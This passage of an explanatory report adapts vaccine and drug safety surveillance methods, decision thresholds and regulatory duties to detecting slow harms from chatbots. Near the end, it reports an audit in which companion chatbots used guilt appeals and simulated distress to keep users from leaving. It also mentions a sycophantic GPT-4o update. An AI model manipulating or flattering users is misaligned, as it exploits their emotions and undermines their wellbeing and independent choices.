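The Vaccine Safety Datalink, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up with health plans in 1990, pioneered this kind of monitoring. It has 13 member organizations, 11 of which share electronic health records, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. *2026 Updates on Vaccine Safety for Viral Illnesses* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the records cover more than 12 million people a year. The records link each person's vaccinations to later diagnoses, so researchers know how many people were vaccinated and when.

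Researchers first tried weekly checks on old records, replaying them as if they were just arriving. In a replay described by Davis (2013) in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the data suggested that a newer whooping cough vaccine caused more seizures than the one it replaced, when it should have caused fewer. The health plans had probably become better at recording seizures over the same years, so more seizures appeared in the data after the newer vaccine arrived. Once the researchers adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

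They also found that their original sequential test could lead to opposite conclusions about the same vaccine, depending on whether they had set it to detect a 20% increase in risk or a doubling. Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, developed MaxSPRT so that they wouldn't have to guess the size of the increase beforehand.

The Datalink has monitored new vaccines this way since 2005. One of its clearest successes was detecting a risk from a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Children who received it had about twice the risk of seizures as children who got the chickenpox vaccine as a separate injection, mostly 7 to 10 days after vaccination. The CDC then recommended separate injections for the first dose in young children, unless parents preferred the combined vaccine.

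Weekly testing is not always faster than waiting for reports. In *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007) ran the test on past records for a rotavirus vaccine that caused a form of bowel obstruction in infants. It would have produced a signal in May 1999, after 16 weeks, about when voluntary reports were starting to reveal the problem. The test's advantage was that it compared the number of cases with an expected number, which was not possible with the reports.

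A result that crosses the threshold can still be a false alarm. Sundaram reports that the Datalink's first analysis of one group of older adults given a vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) signaled a rise in a bleeding disorder. Reviewers read the medical records of 51 patients and found that 40 had a long-standing or unspecified form of the disorder that had begun before vaccination. The association disappeared when the researchers repeated the analysis with confirmed cases.

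### Would it have caught known drug risks?

Vaccines are an easy case because people receive them on a known day and many of the suspected harms follow within weeks. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (Brown et al., 2007) tested the method on drugs, which people may take for years. The study replayed past data from nine health plans for five drugs with known risks, including the painkiller rofecoxib, withdrawn in 2004. The plans had about eight million members over six years, according to *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012).

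MaxSPRT detected the known risk for four of the five drugs, 13 to 39 months after monitoring began. It produced no signal for two negative controls, allergy drugs paired with a harm they were not thought to cause.

The four detections are encouraging, though the researchers knew which harm to look for. The two negative controls are much weaker evidence, because a method with a 30% false-alarm rate would still have a 49% chance of raising no alarm in two tests. The delays are also long, considering that harms such as heart attacks have a clear date and usually bring people to a hospital.

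### Why the threshold doesn't protect against bias

Sequential testing controls false alarms caused by chance, but it assumes that the expected number of cases is right. An error in that number doesn't shrink as data accumulate, and it becomes easier to mistake for a harm.

In the earlier example, a product has ten million users and the slow harm has a background rate of 1 in 1,000 a year. The published thresholds end at 4.32, for 1,000 expected cases, but they rise slowly, so 5 is reasonable here. If the analyst knows the background rate exactly, the harm will typically cross that threshold after about 26 months. But if the true background rate is 3% higher than the analyst thinks, a harmless product will cross it after little more than 13 months.

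Negative controls can show how large such errors are. In *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, Schuemie, Bu and colleagues (2023) used as controls 93 outcomes that the 2009 swine flu vaccine was not believed to cause, such as a bruised toe and hepatitis C, so any signal for one of them counted as a false alarm. The researchers tested the data monthly for nine months in two ways, comparing vaccinated people either with patients from the previous year or with themselves at other times.

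| Method | False alarms, compared with previous year | False alarms, compared with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28.0% | 4.3% |
| MaxSPRT only | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Correction for bias only | 10.8% | 5.4% |
| Both | 5.4% | 4.3% |

In the comparison with the previous year, using only MaxSPRT, which corrects for repeated testing, left the false-alarm rate at more than three times the intended 5%. Correcting for bias made a bigger difference than correcting for repeated testing.

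The correction treats the errors in the negative controls as a guide to the likely error in the result of interest. In the simplest case, a single test, the calculation is:

z = (b − m) / √(s² + v²)

Here b is the logarithm of the estimated rate ratio, s is its standard error, m is the average error in the negative controls, and v is how much those errors vary beyond chance.

Suppose a chatbot appears to raise the rate of a problem by 50%, which makes b 0.405, and suppose s is 0.15. Without the correction, z is 0.405/0.15, or 2.7, well above the 1.64 needed for a one-sided test at the 5% level. If m is 0.1 and v is 0.2, the corrected z is 0.305/0.25, or 1.22, which is too low to count as a signal. More data would reduce s but not v, so even with unlimited data z could reach only about 1.53. To get a clearer answer, the analyst would need a fairer comparison.

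Appendicitis might be a useful negative control for a chatbot. If heavy users appeared to get it more often than other people, the most likely reason would be who they are or how often they see a doctor. Loneliness measured before the chatbot launched could be another negative control, since the chatbot can't have caused it.

But negative controls measure only the biases they share with the harm under study. Depression may lead people to talk to a chatbot, while appendicitis probably doesn't, so finding no link between chatbot use and appendicitis wouldn't rule out the possibility that depression led to chatbot use. Schuemie and colleagues acknowledge that the bias in their controls may differ from the bias in the estimate for the harm under study, which is why they use dozens of controls. When there is bias to correct, the correction also makes real harms harder to detect.

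### When last month's data change

Standard sequential tests also assume that a case, once counted, stays counted. But a doctor may revise a diagnosis, or an auditor may remove it from the records, after the test has used it.

In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro (2026) simulated how wrongly counted cases affect false alarms. Their count-based test had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% with no errors, 8.5% with one wrongly counted case, 11.9% with two and 17.0% with three. These errors matter most early on, when a signal may depend on a handful of cases.

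One remedy is to decide beforehand how many wrongly counted cases to allow for and set the threshold high enough to tolerate that many. With an allowance of three, the false-alarm rate stayed just under 5% even when three cases were wrong. If there were no errors, though, the average wait for a signal was almost 50% longer.

AI companies could face much larger revisions. If a company replaces the classifier that looks for signs of dependence and runs the new one on old conversations, thousands of past cases could appear or disappear at once, and an allowance of three would be useless. It would be better to keep using the old classifier for the sequential test and start a separate test with the new one.

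Missing data cause the opposite error. Insurance claims can take months to arrive, so a recent month may look safer than it was. Jeong, Cho and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* by reducing the expected number of cases to match the share of claims likely to have arrived. If 10 cases are expected but only 60% of claims are in, the expected number should be reduced to 6. Twelve observed cases are then twice the expected number instead of 20% above it.

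Jeong and colleagues replayed monthly data on more than 43 million vaccinated people. Their tests flagged inflammation of the heart muscle and severe allergic reactions before Korean regulators acted on either, and gave no signal for the negative control, a bowel condition. As with the drug test, the researchers already knew which harms were real.

### Waiting years instead of weeks

Nobody is publicly known to monitor an AI product for slow harms with this kind of sequential test. Even in medicine, the method has mostly been used for vaccines. In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 recent studies and found none that applied this rapid monitoring to other medical products. They were searching for vaccine studies, so this is weak evidence that other uses are rare. But they also give a reason to expect that, because the method suits harms that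 appear soon after a brief exposure better than harms such as cancer, which may take years.

The risk window, the period after exposure in which a case counts, needs to change first. Lieu and colleagues used 42 days. If an analyst counted only people who had completed a five-year window, someone who started using a chatbot today would not enter the count until the end of 2031. It is better to add each month of use to the expected number as it happens, and each case to the observed number as it appears.

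A window that covers everything since first use has a different drawback, because it includes the early years when a slow harm has barely begun. Suppose the product in the example had one million users instead of ten million. After three years, it would have caused about 154 cases on top of 3,000 unrelated ones. That gives a ratio of 3.9, which is below the published threshold of 4.32 and so too low for a signal. In the third year alone, it would have caused about 120 cases on top of 1,000, which gives a ratio of 6.9, above the threshold.

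But the analyst would have to choose the third year in advance. Testing each year of use separately and reporting whichever looked worst would again mean too many tests. If nobody knows the latency, the analyst could test several windows and divide the 5% between them, though each window would then need a higher threshold.

The Datalink now often compares people in the first three weeks after a vaccination with people vaccinated a few weeks earlier, on the same calendar day. This removes many differences between people who get vaccinated and people who don't. For a slow harm it would backfire, because the people vaccinated earlier have had longer exposure and are at greater risk. Using the early city as a control for the late one would have the same problem.

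Comparing people with themselves, which worked well for the flu vaccine, has a similar weakness. *Signal detection for recently approved products* reports that this approach detected all the acute harms of three new drugs in its main analysis but was less successful with harms that developed more slowly.

### Looking for a risk that grows with use

An alternative is to test whether the risk changes with time since first use. If a problem is unrelated to the product, there is often no reason for it to be more common in the third year of use than in the first. *Generalised weibull model-based approaches to detect non-constant hazard* (Sauzet and Cornelius, 2022) develops tests that use this idea and need no comparison group.

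The simplest test uses the Weibull model, in which the risk at time t is proportional to t^(a − 1). The risk is constant if a is 1, while if a is 2, it is twice as high after four years as after two. The test produces a signal when the 95% confidence interval for a excludes 1.

This version can miss a risk that rises in the middle of the study and then falls, so Sauzet and Cornelius tried two others. The "double" test fits the model once to the whole period and once to the first half. The "generalized" test uses a more flexible curve. They simulated harms at different times, and the table shows how often each test detected them when the drug caused about 50 cases.

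| When the harm was most common | Double test | Generalized test |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the study | 32% | 79% |
| Middle | 61% | 58% |
| Third quarter | 63% | 5% |

The generalized test detected a late harm no more often than it raised false alarms, so the double test is the better choice for slow harms. The double test would still miss a harm that began after the study ended, or one that raised the risk equally from the first day.

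The larger problem for chatbots is that users' risks can change over time for reasons unrelated to the product. Depression becomes more common during the teenage years. If a group of 13-year-olds started using a harmless chatbot, their risk of depression would rise with every year of use, and the test could easily raise a false alarm. Researchers could instead compare 16-year-olds who have used a chatbot for three years with 16-year-olds who started last month. They would then have to account for differences between early and late adopters.

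Background rates also change for everyone, as the recorded rate of seizures did in the trial run on old vaccine records. Suling and Pigeot describe a version of MaxSPRT that allows for uncertainty in a background rate estimated from limited past data. This helps when the old data contain only 30 cases, but it can't correct for a real change in the rate since then. Correcting for that requires a comparison group measured over the same months, which a staggered launch can provide.

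### Should a new model restart the count?

A monitoring plan also has to specify whether the count restarts when a company replaces its model, because a combined count can hide a dangerous new version. Suppose earlier models had 100 cases where 100 were expected, and a new model then doubles the risk of a harm that appears quickly. By the time the new model has 20 cases where 10 were expected, the combined count is 120 against 110. The log-likelihood ratio is then 0.44, compared with 3.86 if the count had restarted with the new model.

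Restarting can also hide a harm that all the versions share. If four successive models each have 15 cases where 10 were expected, each has a log-likelihood ratio of 1.08, far below the threshold for a signal. Together they have 60 cases where 40 were expected, for a ratio of 4.33, which is above the threshold even in a plan that runs to 100 expected cases.

If every new model also gets its own 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm across ten models is about 40%. Silva and Maro criticize a similar practice in vaccine monitoring, where researchers restart the test after a data revision as though they had not already used part of the 5%.

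For slow harms, the main count should therefore run from a person's first use of the product through every update. A second count could restart at major changes to catch harms that appear quickly, and the 5% would be divided between the two counts. The second count would not reliably show which model caused a slow harm, because most of a person's use may have come before the update.

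## When is a false alarm worth risking?

When monitoring raises an alarm, a company or regulator has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether the harm is real. Acting on a false alarm can frighten people or take something useful away from them, but ignoring a true one leaves more people exposed to the harm.

### A threshold for acting

Let C be the cost of a false alarm, L the cost of a missed or delayed warning, and p the probability that the product really causes the harm. C and L have to be in the same unit, such as the number of people left seriously worse off. Acting is a mistake only if the product is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Waiting is a mistake only if the product is harmful, so its expected cost is p × L. Acting is therefore the better choice when:

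p × L > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides and dividing by C + L gives:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose that restricting a harmless chatbot would leave 2,000 people worse off, and that failing to restrict a harmful one would leave 10,000 worse off. The threshold for restricting a chatbot is then a 2,000/12,000, or about 17%, probability that it is harmful. At that threshold, five alarms in six would be false, and restricting all six chatbots would leave as many people worse off as restricting none.

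L is the net benefit of acting if the harm is real, meaning the harm prevented minus any losses the action causes. If that benefit were half as large, L would be 5,000 and the threshold would rise to 2,000/7,000, or about 29%. Some actions do more harm than good even when the risk is real. For these, L is negative and no probability is high enough to justify acting.

A statistical test alone can't supply p, the chance that an alarm is true, because p also depends on how plausible the harm was beforehand. People will disagree about p, C and L, but the formula shows what their positions imply. For example, someone who would refuse to act on a 50% chance of harm must think that a false alarm is at least as bad as missing a real harm.

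### Labels, design changes and withdrawals

A company usually has options between withdrawing a product and doing nothing. The table uses invented costs for three responses to a harm that would eventually affect 10,000 people.

| Response | People the response leaves worse off | Cases it prevents if the harm is real | Better than doing nothing if p is above | Best of the three if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
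| Warning label | 100 | 2,000 | 5% | 5% to 30% |
| Design change | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 30% to 60% |
| Withdrawal | 4,000 | 10,000 | 40% | above 60% |

A label does little harm if the alarm is false, so even weak evidence can justify one. Withdrawal requires much stronger evidence because everyone who benefits from the product loses it. Withdrawal also has to do more good than the milder options. If p is 50%, withdrawal spares 1,000 people on average compared with doing nothing, but the design change spares 1,500.

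Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* describes how American regulators chose a design change for cured meat in the 1970s. Scientists had found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and ham, react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. But nitrites also prevent botulism, a rare and often fatal food poisoning, and nobody had found a substitute that did everything they do. In 1978 the Department of Agriculture told producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon had no measurable amounts of the suspect chemicals.

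This worked because chemists knew which reaction to block. A company that suspects its chatbot is making people lonelier may not know which feature to change, so it could pay for a design change that prevents little of the harm.

### When more data are worth the wait

Suppose p is 20%, with the original costs of 2,000 and 10,000. Acting now has an expected cost of 1,600 (80% of 2,000), and never acting has an expected cost of 2,000 (20% of 10,000). The company could also run a year-long study that detects a real harm 80% of the time and wrongly finds one 10% of the time.

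If the product is harmful and a year's delay adds 3,000 cases, the expected loss from waiting is 80% × 3,000 + 20% × 10,000, or 4,400. If the product is harmless, the expected loss is 10% × 2,000, or 200. Weighting these by the 20% chance that the product is harmful and the 80% chance that it is harmless gives 1,040. This is less than the expected loss from acting now, so the company should wait for the study. If the delay added 7,000 cases instead, the total would be 1,680, which is more than the expected loss from acting now, so the company should act now.

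A study isn't worth waiting for if its result can't change the decision. If p were 60%, a negative result from this study would lower it only to 25%, still above the 17% threshold.

The harm caused by a delay is easy to underestimate when it appears slowly. People who start using the product during the study may not become ill until years later, so the delay can look harmless when the study ends. A temporary restriction can prevent some of this harm. If a company switches off a suspect feature for a random half of its users, it protects that half and also gets a comparison group.

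### Rofecoxib's four years of warnings

Merck launched the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) in 1999. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a large trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller, according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* The trial had no placebo group, and its researchers concluded that naproxen protected the heart.

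That would explain the whole difference only if naproxen prevented about 80% of heart attacks. The drug's label got a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received the results. In September 2004, a trial that did have a placebo group found a higher risk after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug that month. By then, more than 80 million people had taken it.

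Peter Jüni and colleagues then asked when the evidence had become sufficient. Their cumulative meta-analysis, *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (2004), adds trials in the order their results became available and recalculates the combined result each time. By the end of 2000, the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks. Patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of those in the comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.22 to 4.33. Another year of data hardly changed the estimate. In 11 observational studies, naproxen reduced heart attacks by only about 14%. Jüni and colleagues concluded that rofecoxib should have come off the market several years earlier.

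The case for withdrawal in 2000 was less clear than this suggests. Most of the excess came from comparisons with naproxen, where the risk was 2.9 times as high. In comparisons with a placebo, it was 1.04 times as high, but the confidence interval was wide (0.34 to 3.12). The difference between the two results could easily be due to chance. Recalculating after every trial also makes it more likely that a significant result will appear by chance.

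A warning label needs less evidence than a withdrawal. The evidence by the end of 2000, a doubled risk of heart attacks with a lower confidence limit of 1.22, surely justified a prominent warning and a trial designed to settle the question. Even in 2004, experts disagreed about withdrawal. Claire Bombardier, who led the naproxen trial, told CMAJ (2004) that many members of a group advising Merck had recommended keeping the drug on sale because patients need a choice of treatments.

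L also depended on who took the drug. Jüni and colleagues calculated that rofecoxib would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials, and one for every 70 patients in Tennessee's Medicaid program, more than 40% of whom had a history of heart disease. Short trials of chatbots could underestimate L in the same way if they leave out the most dependent or most unwell people.

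Health records might also have given a warning. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used the records of British family doctors. They compared patients' use of rofecoxib in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier periods. This method produced a signal from the first two years of data, while comparing patients with other patients required three years of data.

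With two years of data, the estimated risk was 3.9 times as high, but it fell to 1.8 times with all the data. The early estimate was probably too high, because when a drug is new, many of a patient's earlier periods fall before their first prescription. The researchers also knew which harm to look for. Still, a signal in 2001 would have come three years before the drug's withdrawal.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that rofecoxib may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks and strokes worldwide. They applied the excess rate from a three-year trial to all 80 million users, many of whom must have taken the drug for much less time, so the estimate is probably too high. Even a tenth of it, 130,000 heart attacks and strokes, would be a very large harm from a delay.

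### The 1995 pill scare

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that contraceptive pills containing gestodene or desogestrel carried about twice as high a risk of blood clots in the veins as older pills. *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (Mansour and Szarewski, 1999) reports that the committee acted before the studies behind the warning were published, and that many doctors received its letter only after the media had covered the news.

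The advice was to finish the current pack and then see a doctor. The Independent reported British Pregnancy Advisory Service figures showing that 41% of women stopped taking the pill immediately. The service is a large abortion provider that sees women with unwanted pregnancies, so this probably overstates how common stopping was. The Independent also reported an official analysis suggesting that one in twenty pill users may have stopped. In *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use*, Martin, Hilton and Kerry examined records from 100 general practices and found that most women switched to another pill and that prescribing barely fell.

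Even so, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6% to 7%. *Health Information and Health Outcomes* (Del Bono, Francesconi and Best, 2011) estimated these increases by comparing the change around October 1995 with the change around October 1994, to allow for the seasons. There was no similar jump in 1996 or 1997. The effect was largest among women under 25 and women in poorer circumstances. Among women aged 36 and over, it was small and could have been zero.

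The pills in the warning carry a higher risk of clots than older pills, though the difference is small. European Medicines Agency figures in *Combined Oral Contraceptives and Venous Thromboembolism* put the rate at 9 to 12 clots a year per 10,000 women, compared with 5 to 7 on older pills. These figures contradict Del Bono and colleagues, who write that later evidence disproved the link, which would make the warning a false alarm. If 10,000 women switched to an older pill for a year, the warning would prevent about four or five clots, but far more of them would become pregnant if they stopped the pill and used no other contraception.

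The committee could have reduced the harm from its warning without waiting for better evidence. It could have briefed doctors first and described the risk as a few extra clots per 10,000 women instead of a doubling. A warning about chatbots would need the same care, since some people might abruptly give up something they rely on.

### Did a warning about antidepressants do harm?

In October 2004 the FDA required its strongest warning, a "black box" on the label, for antidepressants given to children and adolescents. Its analysis of short trials had found that suicidal thoughts or behavior were 1.95 times as common with the drugs as with a placebo (confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98), according to *Antidepressant Prescribing and Suicide/Self-Harm by Young Australians*. The FDA extended the warning to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to watch these patients more closely, not to stop treating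 them.

Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues think the FDA's warnings about pediatric antidepressant use backfired. Their review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), identified 34 studies of what happened afterwards, 11 of which met their standards for research design. According to Howell's summary in *The potential danger of unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, the review linked the warnings to less mental health care, more poisonings with psychiatric drugs and more suicide deaths. Only one study had checked whether doctors monitored patients more closely. HMP Global Learning Network reported Soumerai's conclusion that keeping the warnings may do more harm than good.

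Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, defend the FDA's decision and argue that the evidence that it did harm is weak. Much of the dispute is about studies that compare trends in prescriptions and suicides across whole populations. These studies can show that suicides rose as prescriptions fell, but not that the young people who died were the ones who had missed out on treatment. In a commentary also titled *Duty to Warn*, Goodman and Storch (2020) agree that the warning was justified, but note that the available data are mostly correlational. Goodman isn't a neutral judge, because he chaired the FDA committee whose hearings led to the warning.

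The main question is whether suicides would have risen without the warning. The warning reached the whole country at once, so there was no group still waiting for it to use as a comparison, as there was in the early years of Facebook. The evidence that the drugs can increase suicidal thoughts comes from randomized trials and is stronger than the evidence that the warning increased suicides.

Both claims could be true, since a drug can be risky for some patients while a warning about it puts others off a treatment they need. If Soumerai and colleagues are right, this warning had a negative L, and better evidence about the drugs would not have made it a good idea. Regulators can check for this only if they plan from the start to measure how doctors and patients respond. After two decades, there is only one study of whether doctors did what the FDA wanted, which is too few.

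### How common are false alarms?

Critics of early regulation often cite long lists of scares that came to nothing. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, checked 88 such cases. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the risk didn't exist.

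Four cases qualified as false alarms. One was the warning label that the United States required on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, and another was the FDA's reluctance to allow irradiated food. In the third, the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because it expected a crop disease to return. The fourth and most harmful was the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign.

The 1976 US swine flu vaccination campaign began after 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one died. About 40 million Americans received the vaccine, some of whom died as a result, and the epidemic never came. One member of the government's advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Officials rejected this because they thought distributing the vaccine would take too long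 once people were falling ill. They may have been right about flu, which spreads within weeks. A harm that takes years to develop leaves more time to respond in stages.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. The rest included scares that regulators never acted on and cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks. Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

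Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers labeled many highly uncertain risks as real. He argues that they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a claimed statistical association as proof of cause. With such criteria, they could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which would explain why they found so few false alarms.

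If half of the unsettled cases eventually proved harmless, the count of false alarms would rise from four to nearly 20. The definition also leaves out false alarms that do damage without leading to regulation. After a small 1998 study suggested a link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, vaccination rates in Britain fell, although health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Hansen and colleagues exclude this case because no regulator acted on the scare.

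The 88 cases come from lists of alleged mistakes, not from a sample of all precautionary decisions, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which early regulation goes wrong. The review shows that many famous "false alarms" weren't false, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the next alarm is to be false.

### Acting early without knowing enough

The general problem is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so much a part of daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. The product in the earlier example, with its five-year latency, is an extreme case. By the time half of its cases have appeared, schools and employers may have spent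 five years building their work around it.

Chatbots avoid part of the dilemma because a company can change them centrally. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within three days. But withdrawing an update won't teach a student a skill they never learned or revive a lapsed friendship, and users may resist losing a version they have grown attached to. Collingridge advised favoring decisions that are easy to correct later, which for an AI company could mean keeping an older version available.

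Supporters of the precautionary principle would go further. The principle usually has four parts, which the Independent Institute quotes from Hansen and colleagues: taking preventive action despite uncertainty, putting the burden of proof on those who promote a risky activity, looking for alternatives, and involving the public.

The best argument for precaution against slow harms is that early data will look reassuring whether or not the product is safe. In the example, only 3% of the cases have appeared after two years, so waiting for clear evidence means letting the exposure continue. Shrader-Frechette argues in *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences* that scientists should guard mainly against false claims of an effect in pure science, but that avoiding false denials of harm is more important when human welfare is at stake. Hansen and Tickner add that some companies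 have deliberately manufactured doubt about the dangers of their products, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

The best argument against precaution is that restrictions cause harm too. Hansen and Tickner cite a critic, Graham, who argues that caution about nuclear power left the United States dependent on fossil fuels, and that people now invoke precaution against those fuels as well. They reply that high costs did more than fear to stop nuclear plants from being built, and that orders were falling before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. That may be right about nuclear power, but it doesn't answer the general point that a principle that considers only the risks of a new product will miss the risks of going without it.

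Shifting the burden of proof to companies is also much harder to justify when the harm is slow. If a company had to prove that a chatbot causes no harm after ten years of use, it would first need ten years of users. Requiring such long-term proof before launch would amount to a ban, but regulators could reasonably require a monitoring plan.

Advocates of precaution are right that L may be much larger than the early data suggest, and their critics are right that C is never zero. The threshold accounts for both, which favors acting early on weak evidence when the action would do little harm and can be reversed, and requiring much stronger evidence before removing a product that people depend on.

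### What restricting a chatbot could cost

Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who had used the companion chatbot Replika for more than a month (*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, 2024). Thirty (3%) volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. About a quarter of all participants described positive changes in their lives. More said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with other people (23%) than displaced them (8%), and most didn't say either way.

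Nobody knows what the 30 students would have done without Replika. The survey had no comparison group and included only current users, so it missed anyone who had left because the app made them feel worse. It took place in late 2021, when Replika used scripts written by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines. Those features may explain some of the benefit. On the other hand, other students may have had similar experiences and not mentioned them, since the survey didn't ask.

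Other evidence is less favorable. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* discusses the Replika result alongside a test of 29 chatbots, none of which responded adequately to a crisis. But even if only one in ten of the 30 students was right about Replika's role, that would be 0.3% of users, or 3,000 per million similar users. A slow harm to 1 user in 1,000 would affect 1,000 per million. If the two outcomes were equally serious and the students had nowhere else to turn, withdrawing the app would do more damage than the slow harm.

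Those are large assumptions, but they show why a company should look for a less disruptive response before it considers withdrawal. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when people tried to leave. One companion told a user, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Nobody would lose much without these appeals, so even a small probability that they cause dependence would justify removing them. De Freitas recommends removing guilt appeals and simulated distress while keeping features that can support people, such as constant availability and empathy.

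Abrupt changes can also hurt users. In one survey, Replika users expected to mourn the loss of their companion more than that of any other technology they were asked about, and only the loss of a pet would be worse. A company could therefore restrict a suspect feature for new users first. They aren't attached to it and haven't yet been exposed to it, so a restriction could still prevent most of the harm. For existing users, the company could make the change gradually and with plenty of notice.

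When a product grows quickly, delay exposes more people to possible harm. ChatGPT grew from about 900 million weekly users in late February 2026 to 1.2 billion in September. If the additional 300 million stayed, and ChatGPT eventually harmed 1 in 1,000 of them, that growth would lead to 300,000 cases, almost none of them visible yet. Growth may not lower the threshold, because the number of people who benefit grows too, and doubling both C and L leaves C/(C + L) the same. But a study costs about the same however many people use the product, so an early study becomes more worthwhile as the number of users grows.

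The people who decide whether to act bear only part of these losses. A company that restricts its chatbot loses revenue immediately, and users who rely on it lose support. If the company waits and the harm is real, most of the losses fall years later on users, their families and health services. Suppose the company bears the full loss of 2,000 from a false alarm but only 1,000 of the 10,000 lost through a late warning. Acting is then worthwhile for the company only if the probability of harm is above 67%, but for society as a whole it is worthwhile above 17%.

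Neither mistake harms regulators directly, but they hear more from some of the people affected than from others. Users who lose a companion can complain the same day, as many did when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. Someone whom a chatbot will harm in 2031 doesn't know it yet and has no reason to complain. After a restriction, people whom a chatbot would have helped are just as hard to identify. In the pill scare, the warning did the most harm to young and poorer women, who had no part in deciding how to issue it.

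## Who has to look for slow harms, and who may see the data?

People whom a chatbot will harm in 2031 have no reason to complain today, so someone else has to look for the harm. For medicines, the law gives most of that job to the manufacturer. In the European Union, a drug company must report serious suspected reactions within 15 days, and non-serious ones from within the EU within 90 days. Nobody has to show first that the drug caused the reaction. The company must also send regulators periodic reviews of the drug's safety, with sales figures and an estimate of how many people have taken it. Regulators can order further studies.

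A company that offers a general chatbot has few of these duties. The American Psychological Association (2025) noted in a November health advisory that products such as ChatGPT and Character.AI had little or no monitoring for problems after release. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, no US federal agency regulates chatbots that aren't explicitly used to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Several newer laws cover part of the gap, but most would be far better at detecting a suicide than a dependence that grows over three years.

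### Incident reports under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies most of its monitoring duties to "high-risk" systems. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, instead of 2 August 2026. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027. Lawmakers wrote in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that delays in technical standards and national oversight arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

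Once the duties apply, a company must collect and analyze data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. This is the part of the Act most likely to catch a slow harm, because the company must collect data even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. But the maker of an AI tutor could track how often the tutor gives wrong answers and never test whether students can still write without it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans. The Commission could use that guidance to ask companies for long-term outcomes and the date each person started using the system.

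The duty to report serious incidents is less suited to slow harms. A serious incident includes a death or serious harm to someone's health. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text of the rule, requires the company to report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link with its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the company becomes aware of the incident. For a death, the limit is 10 days, and the company must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, concluded from the Commission's draft guidance that the Commission wants the reporting duty to apply broadly.

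A company could honestly find nothing to report, no matter how broad the scope is. Suppose a product raises the yearly risk of serious depression from 10% to 12%. Among a million users, it causes 20,000 extra cases a year. But those are only one in six of the 120,000 users who become depressed, so the product is probably not the cause in any single case. If the company considers a one-in-six chance too low to be a reasonable likelihood, it will report none of the cases. Drug companies' periodic reviews avoid this problem because they cover the total number of cases as well as individual ones.

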